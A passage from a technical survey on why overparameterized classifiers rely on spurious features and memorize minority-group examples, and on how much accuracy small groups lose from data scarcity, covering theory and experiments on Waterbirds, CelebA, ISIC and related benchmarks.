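so the weight now divides the margin by *c*^(1/*a*) instead of subtracting a constant from it. For *a* = 4 and the Waterbirds ratio of 62.5, the divisor is 2.8 however large the margins become. The final solution of a linear classifier then does depend on the weights.

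The best result in Kini and colleagues' table, 79.9%, is still below the 84.6% that Sagawa and colleagues obtained with group DRO and a strong penalty, though the comparison is rough because the two papers' baselines differ. A plausible reason for the shortfall is that a margin-adjusted loss requires more confidence on the same 56 photographs of waterbirds on land. The network can gain some of that confidence by memorizing those photographs more strongly, which does not help it recognize a new one.

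## Why does a large network memorize minority examples instead of learning from them?

Group weights lose their effect once a network fits every training example, because weighted and unweighted training then approach the same max-margin classifier. This does not explain why that classifier uses the shortcut. A network with enough capacity could reach zero training error by learning to recognise the birds and memorizing the few images it still got wrong. In practice, large networks tend to learn the background and memorize the images whose background does not match the bird.

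### Larger models do worse on the rare groups

*An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* varied model size. All the models in the main experiments minimized the reweighted loss, in which every group counts equally. For CelebA, the model was a 10-layer image network with a width between 1 and 96. For Waterbirds, a fixed pretrained network turned each image into a list of features, a random matrix turned those into up to 10,000 new features, and logistic regression classified the result.

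| Dataset | Model | Worst-group training error | Worst-group test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Width 1 | 12.4% | 25.6% |
| CelebA | Widths with no training errors | 0% | over 60% |
| Waterbirds | 90 random features | 17.7% | 26.6% |
| Waterbirds | Best model with no training errors | 0% | 42.4% |

Average test error fell as the models grew, so someone who chose the size by average error would pick a model that did badly on the rare groups. In the large models, the smallest groups, blond men and waterbirds on land, had the highest error.

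Small models had low worst-group error only when they were trained with group weights. Under empirical risk minimization (ERM), worst-group error was above 50% on CelebA at every model size and about 44% on Waterbirds. A strong ℓ2 penalty lowered the worst-group error of large reweighted models, but on CelebA a small model still had the lowest worst-group error.

The small reweighted models show that training can find patterns that work in every group. Large models could use the same patterns, but something leads them to a different solution.

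### Simulations with a controllable shortcut

The paper uses simulated data to find out which properties of the data matter. There are 3,000 training examples, each with 100 core features and 100 shortcut features. Each core feature is the label, +1 or −1, plus noise with variance 100. Each shortcut feature is the attribute, also +1 or −1, plus noise with variance 1. The attribute matches the label in 90% of the examples.

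Averaging the 100 shortcut features reveals the attribute almost exactly, so the shortcut features alone predict the right label for about 90% of examples. Averaging the core features leaves noise with a standard deviation of 1, so they alone predict the right label for only 84%. But the core features are equally accurate in all groups, and a reweighted model with unlimited data would use only them.

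A small model had the lowest worst-group test error, 28.5%, while the error of large models levelled off at around 55%. A control experiment centred the shortcut features on zero in every example, which removed their information about the attribute. A large model then had the lowest worst-group error, so the shortcut features were the reason large models had done worse.

Two further experiments varied the conditions:

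- **Majority share.** Large models did worse in the worst group as the share of majority examples grew. When the share was 50%, large models did better than all the small ones.
- **Spurious-core information ratio.** This is the noise variance of the core features divided by that of the shortcut features, so a high ratio means a cleaner shortcut. Small models beat large ones only when the ratio was at least about 1.

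According to the paper, training favours solutions that memorize few examples. In the first simulation, a model that uses only the shortcut must memorize the 300 minority examples. A model that uses only the core must memorize about 476 examples, the 16% where noise puts the core on the wrong side. If the groups were equal in size, using only the shortcut would leave 1,500 examples to memorize, so training would favour the core.

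The count is only a rough guide. Large models begin to do worse at an information ratio of roughly 1, even though the core feature alone misclassifies only 16% of the examples there and the shortcut alone misclassifies about 23%. The count also compares using only one feature or the other, while a real classifier can combine them.

### What memorizing an example costs

A linear model makes the argument precise. Each input has one core feature, one shortcut feature and *N* noise features:

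$$x_{\mathrm{core}}\sim\mathcal N(y,\sigma_{\mathrm{core}}^2),\qquad x_{\mathrm{spu}}\sim\mathcal N(a,\sigma_{\mathrm{spu}}^2),\qquad x_{\mathrm{noise}}\sim\mathcal N\left(0,\tfrac{S}{N}I_N\right)$$

The noise features of one example form a vector whose squared length is close to *S*. If *N* is much larger than the number of examples *n*, the noise vectors of different examples are almost at right angles. The model can then memorize example *i* by adding a multiple α*_i* of that example's noise vector to its weights. This changes the score of example *i* by α*_i S* and hardly affects any other example, in the training set or outside it. In the paper, an example counts as memorized if |α*_i*| is at least a constant divided by *S*.

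The max-margin classifier points in the same direction as the shortest weight vector that gives every example a margin of at least 1. Raising one example's margin by δ requires |α*_i*| = δ/*S*, which adds α*_i*²*S* = δ²/*S* to the squared length of the weights. Let *m_i* be the margin that example *i* gets from the core and shortcut features alone. If the noise vectors are exactly at right angles, the squared length to minimize is

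$$\|w\|^2=w_c^2+w_s^2+\frac{1}{S}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max(0,\,1-m_i)^2$$

where *w_c* and *w_s* are the weights on the core and the shortcut. The last term looks like an ordinary training loss in which every example counts once, whatever weights the original loss used.

The paper compares two extreme ways of fitting the data. First, suppose the model uses only the shortcut, and the shortcut has no noise. With *w_s* = 1, every majority example has a margin of 1 and needs no memorization. Every minority example has a margin of −1 and must gain 2, at a cost of 4/*S*. With *n*_min minority examples, the total is

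$$\|w\|^2=1+\frac{4\,n_{\min}}{S}$$

Now suppose the model uses only the core. Noise gives the core feature the wrong sign in a share Φ(−1/σ_core) of the examples, where Φ is again the normal distribution function. Each of these examples must gain at least 1, so on average over datasets

$$\|w\|^2\ \ge\ \Phi\left(-\frac{1}{\sigma_{\mathrm{core}}}\right)\frac{n}{S}$$

The weights needed to use the shortcut grow with the number of minority examples, while those needed to use the core feature grow with the total number of examples. For σ_core = 1, the bound for the core feature is 0.16*n*/*S*. If *S* is small compared with *n*, the shortcut is certain to need smaller weights when the minority share is below about 4%. The paper proves bounds of the same form with unspecified constants and allows a little noise in the shortcut.

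Its main theorem covers every separating classifier, including those that use both features. The max-margin classifier has a worst-group error of at least 2/3, with high probability, if *N* is large enough and the following conditions hold:

- The majority share is at least 1 − 1/2001.
- There are at least 100 minority examples.
- The core noise σ²_core is at least 1.
- The shortcut noise σ²_spu is at most 1/(16 log(100 *n*_maj)), where *n*_maj is the number of majority examples.
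- The squared noise length *S* is at most *n*_maj/600².

The last condition keeps the weight norm needed for memorization high. If *S* were larger than *n*, memorizing every example would require a smaller norm than giving either feature a weight of 1.

The theorem also covers a reweighted linear model with no noise features, so it cannot memorize examples. Its worst-group error is below 1/4 when the majority share is the same, σ²_core = 1, the shortcut is noiseless and data is unlimited.

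The theorem requires at least 2,000 majority examples for every minority example, far more than any benchmark has (Waterbirds has 19). It proves that memorization can produce this failure, but the evidence that this happens at ordinary imbalances comes from the simulations and the experiments with real images.

### The count on Waterbirds

A model that relies on the background in Waterbirds must memorize the 240 minority images. A model that relies on a core feature with error rate *e* must memorize 4,795*e* images. The shortcut needs less memorization when

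$$4{,}795\,e>240,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad e>5.0\%$$

At an error rate of 2%, the core feature would leave 96 images to memorize, and at 10% it would leave 480. Comparing these numbers is enough if both cues take only two values and have the same scale, because every exception then needs the same amount of memorization. But real features vary in strength, and an image that the core feature classifies correctly by a small margin also needs some memorization.

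The value of *e* is uncertain. Kirichenko and colleagues' retrained last layer had an average error of 5.8% on Waterbirds, which would correspond to 278 training images. The two strategies may therefore be close, and a difference in scale could determine which one the network uses. Group weights leave the count unchanged, but discarding majority images changes it, so subsampling is a natural test of the theory.

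The relevant count for CelebA is among men, because gender is a useful shortcut mainly for them. Only 2.0% of men are blond, so a network that uses gender to label men as not blond has to memorize only the blond men. It would have to memorize more examples if it relied on hair colour and misread it for more than 2% of men. The large CelebA networks also failed most often on blond men.

### When the core feature is perfect

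Nagarajan and colleagues show that the max-margin classifier can use the shortcut even when the core features predict every label correctly, because separating every example with core features alone may still require large weights. The count would be zero in this case, so the count alone would give the shortcut no advantage.

They began by turning images of handwritten digits into many random features and finding the shortest weight vector that separated two sets of digits with a margin of 1. This vector became longer as they added training images. They don't explain the growth but suspect that larger samples contain more unusual or difficult images.

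Let *w*_all be the shortest vector that separates all the examples using only the core features, and let *w*_min be the shortest that separates just the minority examples. Since there are few minority examples, *w*_min is usually much shorter. Nagarajan and colleagues call this difference a geometric skew. A classifier can therefore keep its weights small by using the shortcut for the majority and a short core-feature vector for the minority.

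The argument takes only a few steps if the shortcut is +1 or −1. Let *w_s* be the shortcut's weight and *w*_inv the weights on the core features in the max-margin solution. The shortcut lowers the margin of every minority example by *w_s*, so the core features must supply 1 + *w_s* there. This requires

$$\|w_{\mathrm{inv}}\|\ge(1+w_s)\,\|w_{\min}\|$$

But *w*_all, which puts no weight on the shortcut, is also a valid solution, so the max-margin solution can't be longer than *w*_all. Together, the two facts give an upper limit on the shortcut's weight.

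For the majority, the core features must supply 1 − *w_s*, which requires ‖*w*_inv‖ ≥ (1 − *w_s*)‖*w*_all‖. A solution with little weight on the shortcut is therefore nearly as long as *w*_all, and it can't be the shortest if the cheap solution exists. With *r* = ‖*w*_min‖/‖*w*_all‖, the theorem of Nagarajan and colleagues is

$$1-2\sqrt r\ \le\ w_s\ \le\ \frac1r-1$$

If *r* is 0.01, the shortcut's weight is at least 0.8. Reversing the shortcut in an example with a margin of 1 then lowers the margin by at least 1.6, so the classifier gets the example wrong. The guarantee is weaker at moderate imbalances. If squared length grew in proportion to the number of examples, as it does when the model memorizes all of them, *r* would be about 0.22 for Waterbirds and the lower limit would be only 0.05, though the true weight could be much larger.

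A dataset of four points, one for each combination of class and shortcut value, has no geometric skew. The core feature equals the label in every example, so the weight that separates the minority points also separates the majority points. This makes *r* equal to 1 and the upper limit on *w_s* zero. Adding copies of the four points makes the dataset no harder to separate. But real photographs of waterbirds on water differ from one another, so separating a thousand of them takes more weight than separating a few dozen.

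In their digit task, the max-margin classifier's accuracy on data with the shortcut reversed fell steadily as the shortcut's correlation with the label in training increased. They also trained a deep network on small photographs containing a coloured line correlated with the class. The network's accuracy fell by at least 10 percentage points when the correlation changed. They attribute this drop to geometric skew because the network's weights grew as it fitted more photographs.

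### How memorization removes the need for the core feature

Noise features let a model fit the minority examples without using the core feature, as in the linear task of Puli and colleagues. *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) compares linear models trained with and without such features. The core feature matched the label, while the shortcut was five times as large but matched it only 90% of the time. Without noise features, the model relied first on the shortcut and then on the core feature, and it classified new minority examples well. With noise features, it memorized the minority examples in the training set and never learned to classify new ones.

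The formula for the squared length shows how much the model uses each feature. Suppose that the core feature equals the label and that the shortcut has scale *B*. If there are many majority examples, the core and shortcut together must supply nearly all of their margin. Let *q* be the shortcut's part of that margin and 1 − *q* the core's part. Each minority example then has a margin of 1 − 2*q* before memorization, and the squared length is

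$$(1-q)^2+\frac{q^2}{B^2}+\frac{4\,n_{\min}\,q^2}{S}$$

The value of *q* that minimizes it is

$$q=\frac{1}{1+\dfrac{1}{B^2}+\dfrac{4\,n_{\min}}{S}}$$

As *S* approaches zero, memorization becomes infeasible and *q* goes to zero, as in the dataset with four points. With 10 minority examples, *B* = 10 and *S* = 100, *q* is 0.71. A new minority example then has a margin of about −0.42, so the model misclassifies it even though the core feature perfectly predicts the label. If *S* is 10 instead, *q* is 0.20 and the model classifies the example correctly.

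The shortcut contributes more than the core when 1/*B*² + 4*n*_min/*S* is below 1. This requires a large scale and few exceptions, as does the proof by Puli and colleagues. If the features have the same scale, then under this formula, the shortcut never contributes more than half of the margin.

Bayat and colleagues prove a stronger result, in which a linear model that fits all the training data predicts the attribute instead of the label for nearly every new example. One of their conditions, that the number of noise features be much larger than log *n*, seems too weak, because a linear model with far fewer inputs than examples can't fit all the exceptions in training and then get them wrong in new data from the same source. The model needs enough noise features to memorize a sizeable share of the examples.

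### Memorization in deep networks

Deep networks have no separate list of noise features, so a test of this account needs another definition of memorization. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, compares networks trained with and without the example in question:

$$\mathrm{mem}(i)=\Pr[\text{correct on }x_i\mid\text{trained with }x_i]-\Pr[\text{correct on }x_i\mid\text{trained without }x_i]$$

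The probabilities are over the randomness of training. The score is near 1 if the network classifies the example correctly only when that example is in its training set.

Bayat and colleagues estimated memorization scores on Waterbirds and found higher values for minority groups than for majority groups under ERM. This confirms that networks memorize minority images. However, Feldman shows that the average memorization score equals the expected generalization gap, apart from a negligible difference in sample size. In the ERM network of Sagawa and colleagues, that gap was 40 percentage points for waterbirds on land, so the average score in that group must have been around 0.4. The scores are therefore another measure of the gap and do not show whether memorization caused the network to rely on the background.

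You, Dai and colleagues (2025) later looked for memorization inside the network. In *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, they set the most influential channels of a ResNet-50 to zero, at most three at a time. Training accuracy on Waterbirds changed by up to 12 percentage points in the minority groups but by at most about two in the majority groups. They report that accuracy on minority test images stayed relatively stable, which suggests that the channels mattered mainly for particular training images. If minority images were simply closer to the decision boundary, so that any damage to the network changed more of their predictions, test accuracy would probably have changed too.

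However, their network had not memorized most of the minority images. It correctly classified only 47.8% of the landbirds on water and 69.6% of the waterbirds on land in training, compared with 35.7% and 57.0% in the test set. These gaps of 12 to 13 points are much larger than those in the majority groups, but most of the network's error rate on minority test images was already present in training.

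*FairDropout* (2025) reports a similar pattern for CelebA. Changing the prediction for a minority example required switching off fewer neurons than for an example from another group. Switching off the neurons that mattered most for one minority example also reduced worst-group training accuracy less than switching off those that mattered most for an example from another group. The second result is harder to explain by distance from the decision boundary, and fits the idea that some neurons serve individual minority examples.

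Other researchers have used signs of memorization to improve training:

- Bayat and colleagues trained two networks on random halves of the data, so that each image had a prediction from a network that had not seen it. They then adjusted the class scores in a new training run so that images with wrong held-out predictions had a higher loss. Worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 90.5%, compared with 47.2% for ERM, using group labels only for validation.
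- You and colleagues continued training while making the network's features agree with those of a copy that lacked 0.01% of its neurons. With a ResNet-50, this raised worst-group accuracy by 16.9 percentage points on Waterbirds and 10.8 on CelebA.
- Kumar identified minority images by how sensitive the trained network's fit to them was, and rebalanced training accordingly. This raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds to 80.8%, five percentage points below the result with true group labels.

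The first and third methods work partly because memorization helps find the minority examples, which then have more influence on training. You et al. also describe their method as an implicit rebalancing of the loss. These gains are therefore good evidence that memorization helps identify minority examples, but weaker evidence that preventing memorization makes a network learn the core feature.

Minority examples also differ from one another, although the linear theory above treats them all alike apart from random noise. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) analyses how margins grow during training in a simplified model. Margin growth always slows down for majority examples, but for a minority example it can speed up or slow down, depending on how strongly the shortcut and the core feature appear in that example.

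The linear theory also assumes fixed features, whereas a deep network learns them. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) tried to estimate memorization scores with less compute by training only the last layer, on features from a network that had seen all the data. This failed completely to detect memorized examples, and they conclude that most memorization happens in the earlier layers. The Waterbirds models with random features could memorize only in the final linear layer, because nothing else was trainable. Their worst-group error rose with size, as it did for the fully trained CelebA networks, so the pattern doesn't depend on where memorization happens, although only the Waterbirds models resemble the ones in the theorem.

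The theorem also assumes that the shortcut is less noisy than the core feature. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* acknowledges that this may not hold, and that a core feature might be accurate but too complex for training to favour. Geometric skew is one way this can happen.

### When memorization helps

Feldman argues that a learner may have to memorize some examples to reach the lowest possible average error. In his model, each class consists of many subpopulations, such as bird species photographed in different conditions, and most of them are rare. Some appear only once in the training data. If the learner can't predict the label of such an example from the rest of the data, it has to memorize that label to classify similar examples correctly later. A single example isn't enough to distinguish a rare subpopulation that will appear again from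 a one-off outlier, so the learner must memorize both.

For instance, if there are 50,000 training examples and 50,000 subpopulations, and the *i*-th most common subpopulation has a frequency proportional to 1/*i*, about 17% of the examples are the only ones from their subpopulation. Failing to fit one of these examples raises a learner's expected error by at least about 0.47/50,000. With ten balanced classes, the optimal error is about 15%, and Feldman estimates that a learner that doesn't fit these examples has an error about seven percentage points higher.

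Feldman and Zhang tested the theory on ImageNet by training 2,000 networks, each on a random 70% of the images. About 32% of the training images had memorization scores of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing a random set of the same size lowered it by 2.6. They also found 1,462 test images, 2.9% of the test set, for which a memorized training image of the same class made a correct prediction noticeably more likely. For 1,298 of these, only one training image had this effect, and the training and test images usually looked alike.

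These results are consistent with the linear theory because the two accounts make different assumptions about what carries over to new examples. The noise vectors in the linear model are random, so memorizing one example can't help with another. Feldman assumes that the prediction for one member of a subpopulation affects the predictions for the others. For example, a network may recognise a rare seabird after memorizing the only other photograph of one, but it gains nothing useful from memorizing the pattern of leaves behind a common gull.

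Feldman's argument also requires labels that can't be predicted from the rest of the data. If the network recognises the bird, it can usually predict the label of a waterbird on land from the 1,057 waterbirds on water, without memorizing the example. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) lists two further assumptions: rare subpopulations make up a significant part of the data, for example 5–10%, and the learner can't distinguish atypical examples from noise. *Long-Tail Theory under Gaussian Mixtures* (2023) also finds that learners need to memorize rare examples, but not rare noisy ones.

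Memorization can also be harmless. Bayat and colleagues fitted a curve to noisy data using one core input and a set of inputs specific to each example. When the example-specific inputs were weak, the model learned the true curve and used those inputs only to fit the remaining noise, so it still predicted new points well. When they were ten times as strong, the model relied on them and only partly learned the curve. Increasing *S* in the formula for *q* has a similar effect.

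Memorized features may even help with combinations that never appeared in training. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (Zhou, Ma and Ge, 2025) proves that, in a linear setting, a model that has memorized examples of rare features separately can classify examples that combine them in a new way. In the paper's experiments with neural networks on simple data, this ability depended on the architecture.

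Limiting memorization for everyone can therefore hurt small groups. Feldman considers an example with ten classes and two subgroups, each with 5,000 subpopulations. One subgroup has 50,000 training examples and the other has 10,000. Limiting every memorization score to 0.5 raises the expected error by about 1.5 percentage points in the larger subgroup and 3.5 in the smaller one, even though neither has a shortcut. He suggests regularizing the groups by different amounts to balance these increases, which would require knowing each example's group.

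## How much accuracy is lost simply because a group is small?

Waterbirds on land have both a misleading background and too few training examples. Measuring the effect of the shortage alone requires a task without misleading backgrounds.

### A classifier with no shortcut to learn

Suppose each input *x* is a list of 512 numbers and its label *y* is +1 or −1, equally often. The input equals *y*μ plus independent standard normal noise in every entry, where μ is a fixed vector of Euclidean length 2. The two classes are clouds of points centred at μ and −μ. The labels are all correct, and the input contains no shortcut features.

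The best classifier takes the sign of μ · *x*. It is wrong only when the noise along μ outweighs the distance of 2, which happens with probability Φ(−2), or 2.3%. A learner that doesn't know μ can estimate its direction from *n* training examples by flipping the sign of the negative ones and averaging:

$$\hat w=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n y_i x_i$$

The average equals μ plus noise with variance 1/*n* in each entry. Over 512 entries, this noise adds about 512/*n* to the squared length of ŵ without making it point any more towards μ. The error on new examples is then approximately

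$$\mathrm{Err}(n)\approx\Phi\left(-\frac{\|\mu\|^2}{\sqrt{\|\mu\|^2+512/n}}\right)$$

For the four group sizes in Waterbirds, the formula gives these values:

| Training examples | Error on new examples |
|---|---|
| 56 | 13.5% |
| 184 | 6.2% |
| 1,057 | 2.9% |
| 3,498 | 2.5% |
| Unlimited | 2.3% |

With 56 examples, the classifier loses 11 percentage points of accuracy just because it has so little data. Getting within one percentage point of the best possible error takes about 700 examples. The loss also depends on the number of inputs. With 2,048 inputs, the number of features a ResNet-50 produces, and the same distance between the classes, the error at 56 examples is 26.5%.

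This does not show up in the training error. Each training example's own noise is part of the average, which raises its score by about 512/56 = 9.1 above the expected score of 4 for a new example. The classifier therefore gets nearly all of its 56 training examples right. Group weights would not help, because giving all 56 examples the same larger weight does not change the direction of the average.

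The 13.5% figure is not an estimate for waterbirds on land, because a network can also learn about those birds from the 1,057 photographs of waterbirds on water. The learner in this example has no other group to learn from.

### Noise, bias and variance

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, split each group's error into three parts. They imagine drawing many training sets of the same size and training a model on each. For a given input, let *y*\* be the best possible prediction, ŷ the prediction of one of these models, and ỹ the majority vote of all the models.

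- **Noise** is the probability that the true label differs from *y*\*.
- **Bias** is 1 if the majority vote ỹ differs from *y*\*, and 0 otherwise.
- **Variance** is the probability that a single model's prediction ŷ differs from the majority vote.

In the example with 512 inputs, the estimates of μ scatter evenly around the true value, so the majority vote agrees with the best classifier and the bias is zero. The 2.3% is noise, and the other 11 points at *n* = 56 come from variance.

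More examples from the same source mainly reduce variance. Reducing noise requires additional variables, such as the result of another medical test, and reducing bias usually requires a more flexible model.

Bias and variance don't simply add up when error is the share of wrong predictions. Where the majority vote is wrong, variance lowers the error, because any model that differs from the vote is right. Suppose 80% of the models classify an image of a waterbird on land as a landbird. The bias for that image is 1, the variance is 0.2, and the error is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. A strong shortcut can therefore appear as bias, and more data in the same proportions could make the mistake more consistent.

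Variance can be estimated by retraining on resampled data, but *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) notes that researchers often can't estimate noise or bias directly, because they don't have the best possible classifier to compare with. Chen and colleagues got conflicting noise estimates for Adult, a census dataset for predicting whether someone earns over $50,000. One method put the noise for men between 10% and 19%, and another put it at no more than 4%. Both methods gave a lower upper limit for women. Differences in bias between two models are easier to estimate, because the noise is the same for both.

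### Measured learning curves

A learning curve gives the error as a function of the number of training examples. Chen and colleagues model it separately for each group *a*:

$$\mathrm{Err}_a(n_a)\approx\alpha_a\,n_a^{-\beta_a}+\delta_a$$

The first term shrinks as the group grows, and δ*_a* is the error that remains with unlimited data. On Adult, a random forest missed 44.8% of the women with high incomes and 38.8% of the men. This gap had fallen by 40% as the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 people. But extrapolating the fitted curves to unlimited data gives a gap of about 4 percentage points, so two thirds of the remaining 6-point gap would persist. The gap in how often the model wrongly predicted a high income for people without one was about 8 points and would hardly change.

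Group size was an even poorer guide to accuracy when Chen and colleagues predicted deaths in intensive care from the clinical notes of 25,879 patients. Hispanic patients, 3.4% of the total, had the lowest loss of five ethnic groups, lower than White patients, who made up 70.8%. Hispanic and Black patients had similar death rates, 10.3% and 10.9%, but very different error rates. More training data reduced the loss in every group, but the losses seemed to be approaching different limits.

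Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, add a term for the total number of training examples *n*, so that data from other groups can help:

$$\mathrm{loss}_g\approx\frac{S_g}{n_g^{\,p_g}}+\frac{T_g}{n^{\,q_g}}+\delta_g$$

where *S_g* and *T_g* are constants that set the size of the two effects. They fitted this formula to five datasets by training on subsets of different sizes and compositions. One of these, CIFAR-4, is well suited to isolating the effect of scarcity. The model must tell whether the subject of a small photograph moves by air or by land, and the groups are animals (birds and horses) and vehicles (planes and cars). Each group has the same balance of classes, so being an animal says nothing about the label. For the ISIC skin images, they removed every photograph with a coloured patch.

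The table gives the fitted exponent *p_g* for each group, and how much of the group-specific term disappears when the group doubles in size.

| Dataset and prediction | Groups | Exponents | Reduction from doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-4, air or land | Animals / vehicles | 0.47 / 0.54 | 28% / 31% |
| ISIC, malignant or benign | Age 55 and over / under 55 | 0.20 / 0.13 | 13% / 9% |
| Mooc, earning a course certificate | Up to secondary education / beyond | 0.14 / 0.068 | 9% / 5% |
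| Goodreads, rating of a book | History / fantasy | 0.074 / 0.020 | 5% / 1% |
| Adult, high income | Women / men | 0.018 / 0.21 | 1% / 14% |

For CIFAR-4, the exponents are close to 0.5, so halving this part of the error takes about four times as many examples. The *C*/√*n* adjustment that Sagawa and colleagues added to group DRO also uses an exponent of 0.5. For the other datasets, doubling a group's size reduces this part of the error much less.

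The individual values are not very reliable. Rolf and colleagues warn against reading them literally, since a range of parameters can fit the same data. A term with an exponent of 0.018 falls by only 9% as the number of women grows from 50 to 10,000. It is almost a constant, which may be why the fit gives women a limiting error δ of zero and men one of 16%. A limiting error of zero would mean that women's incomes could be predicted perfectly with enough data, which is surely false.

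Rolf and colleagues also varied each group's share while keeping the total number of examples fixed. The average loss over the whole population rose sharply when animals made up less than 10% of CIFAR-4's training data, or when older patients made up less than about 20% of ISIC's. Sampling the rare group more often and group DRO both helped most in such skewed datasets, but they reduced the loss less than a better mix of examples would have.

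### When examples from other groups help

Suppose that a second group, alongside the small one with 56 examples and 512 inputs, has unlimited examples. Its classes also lie at a distance of 2 from zero, but along a direction at an angle θ to μ. A classifier trained only on the second group has an error of Φ(−2 cos θ) on the small one. For any angle up to about 56 degrees, this is below the 13.5% error from training on the 56 examples alone, so plenty of data from a rather different group can give higher accuracy than a few examples from the group itself.

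It is usually better to combine the two. Rolf and colleagues give the example of a linear regression in which both groups share the same *d* weights but have different constants. The expected squared error in group *g* is then

$$\sigma^2\left(1+\frac{1}{n_g}+O\!\left(\frac{d}{n}\right)\right)$$

where σ² is the noise variance. Everyone's data help to estimate the weights, and the group's own examples are needed only for its constant. This may be why Chen and colleagues found, in preliminary tests, that training a separate classifier for each group raised the error in both groups.

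In the fitted curves, the total number of examples had an effect on Goodreads, Mooc and Adult, and on the younger ISIC patients. It had almost no effect on CIFAR-4 or the older ISIC patients. That is plausible for CIFAR-4, where learning to tell birds from horses does little to help a network tell planes from cars.

Data from other groups can even hurt performance. Of the 16,965 images in the full ISIC training set, 7,401 came from the SONIC study, which contributed only benign lesions. Leaving SONIC out raised the AUROC on images from the other studies from 0.890 to 0.905. AUROC is the probability that the model scores a malignant lesion higher than a benign one. The model's fitted formula can't represent this harm because its predicted loss never rises as data are added.

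In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) looked for a way to predict which groups need their own data. They trained a model on a random part of a dataset, then retrained its last layer on each of 11 equal-sized datasets, in which one subgroup's share rose from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. In chest X-rays, accuracy on older patients was the same whether the retraining data contained no older patients or only older patients. In a set of skin images, retraining without images from one source lowered accuracy on that source by almost 10%. The slopes, or the change in accuracy as a group's share goes from 0% to 100%, ranged from 0 to 0.14.

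The distance between the two subgroups in the model's features, among examples of the same class, predicted a group's slope better than the group's share of the original training data, the model's initial accuracy on it, or its class imbalance. None of those three predicted the slope consistently. Alloula and colleagues measured the distance by total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap.

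They illustrate the idea with coloured digits that a network must sort into odd and even. Red and green digits had similar features, and accuracy on either colour hardly depended on its share of the data. The distance between the features of digits above and below five was 0.17, about twice that between the colours, and accuracy on each set dropped sharply when its share became small. Even 0.17 is a modest distance, since with equal numbers of both sets, the best rule for guessing a digit's set from its features would be right only 58.5% of the time.

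They also prove a bound for two classifiers that use the same features but had different mixes of groups in training. If the distance between the subgroups within each class is at most ε, then

$$|\mathrm{Acc}'_a-\mathrm{Acc}''_a|\le 2\varepsilon+|\mathrm{Acc}'-\mathrm{Acc}''|$$

where the left side is the change in accuracy for group *a* and the last term is the change in overall accuracy. The bound is loose. At ε = 0.17 it allows a change of at least 34 points, more than any slope they measured. The correlations are stronger evidence, and they ranged from 0.33 to 0.93 when the whole network was trainable. In one test, a penalty reduced the separation by 13% and the slope fell from 0.01 to 0.00, but an effect that small settles little about cause.

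### A lower bound set by the minority group

These experiments don't show whether a better algorithm could make up for missing minority examples by using the majority examples more effectively. *Undersampling is a Minimax Optimal Robustness Intervention in Nonparametric Classification* (Chatterji, Haque and Hashimoto, 2023) proves that no algorithm can do so in the worst case.

In their setting, each input is a single number between 0 and 1. The learner has *n*_maj majority examples and *n*_min minority examples, and knows which group each example belongs to. The test data contain both groups equally often. The distributions can have almost any shape, but their densities must be 1-Lipschitz, meaning that the density can't change between two points by more than the distance between them.

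The excess risk is the expected test error minus the error of the best possible classifier. For each algorithm one finds the distribution on which its excess risk is highest, and the minimax excess risk is the lowest value that any algorithm achieves on this measure. When the minority group is one of the two classes, Chatterji and colleagues prove that

$$\text{minimax excess risk}\ \ge\ \frac{1}{600\,n_{\min}^{1/3}}$$

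The number of majority examples does not appear. To classify a point, the learner has to determine which class is more common there. With unlimited majority data, it could estimate the majority density exactly, but it still couldn't determine where the minority density is higher.

The exponent comes from a construction that is hard for every learner:

1. Divide the interval into *K* equal bins. In each bin, raise the minority density slightly in one half and lower it by the same amount in the other.
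2. The Lipschitz condition limits the size of these changes to about 1/*K*. Working out which half is the raised one takes about *K*² minority examples in that bin.
3. Each bin receives only about *n*_min/*K* minority examples. If *K* is around the cube root of *n*_min, the learner is often guessing.
4. Wrong guesses cost about 1/*K* in total error, which is proportional to *n*_min^(−1/3).

Chatterji and colleagues also prove that this rate is attainable, by a simple method that keeps equally many examples of each group.

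Only the rate at which the bound shrinks is informative, because its values are so small. The bound guarantees an excess error of just 0.04 percentage points with 56 minority examples, and only 0.17 with a single example. Halving it takes eight times as many minority examples, or 448 instead of 56.

Excess error on a particular dataset can fall faster than the worst-case rate, partly because the hardest distribution changes with the number of examples. Both CIFAR-4 groups improved faster than *n*^(−1/3). The excess error of the classifier with 512 inputs also falls faster, eventually in proportion to 1/*n*, because the classifier is limited to flat boundaries and the true boundary is flat. Without that kind of restriction, adding inputs makes the worst-case rate much slower. Repeating the bin argument with *D* inputs gives a rate of *n*^(−1/(*D*+2)), so with ten inputs, halving the excess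 error would take 4,096 times as many examples.

A second theorem covers groups that follow the same rule for the label but differ in which inputs are common. Here majority examples can help where the groups overlap. Let τ be the overlap, defined as one minus the total variation distance between the two groups' inputs. Then

$$\text{minimax excess risk}\ \ge\ \frac{1}{200\left[(2-\tau)\,n_{\min}+\tau\,n_{\mathrm{maj}}\right]^{1/3}}$$

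The expression in square brackets acts as an effective number of examples. With 56 minority and 1,057 majority examples, it is 112 when there is no overlap, 162 when τ is 0.05, and 1,113 when the groups are identical. Majority examples begin to matter once τ exceeds about *n*_min/*n*_maj, which is 0.05 here.

Chatterji and colleagues consider that much overlap unlikely in real datasets, but the amount of overlap depends on what counts as the input. Photographs with land and water backgrounds overlap very little as images, but the same species appear on both, so a description of the bird alone could overlap almost completely. The theorem assumes only that the rule for the label varies smoothly, which gives no basis for ignoring the background. Pretrained features may be closer to a description of the bird alone, which would be consistent with the groups that did well without any retraining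 data of their own.

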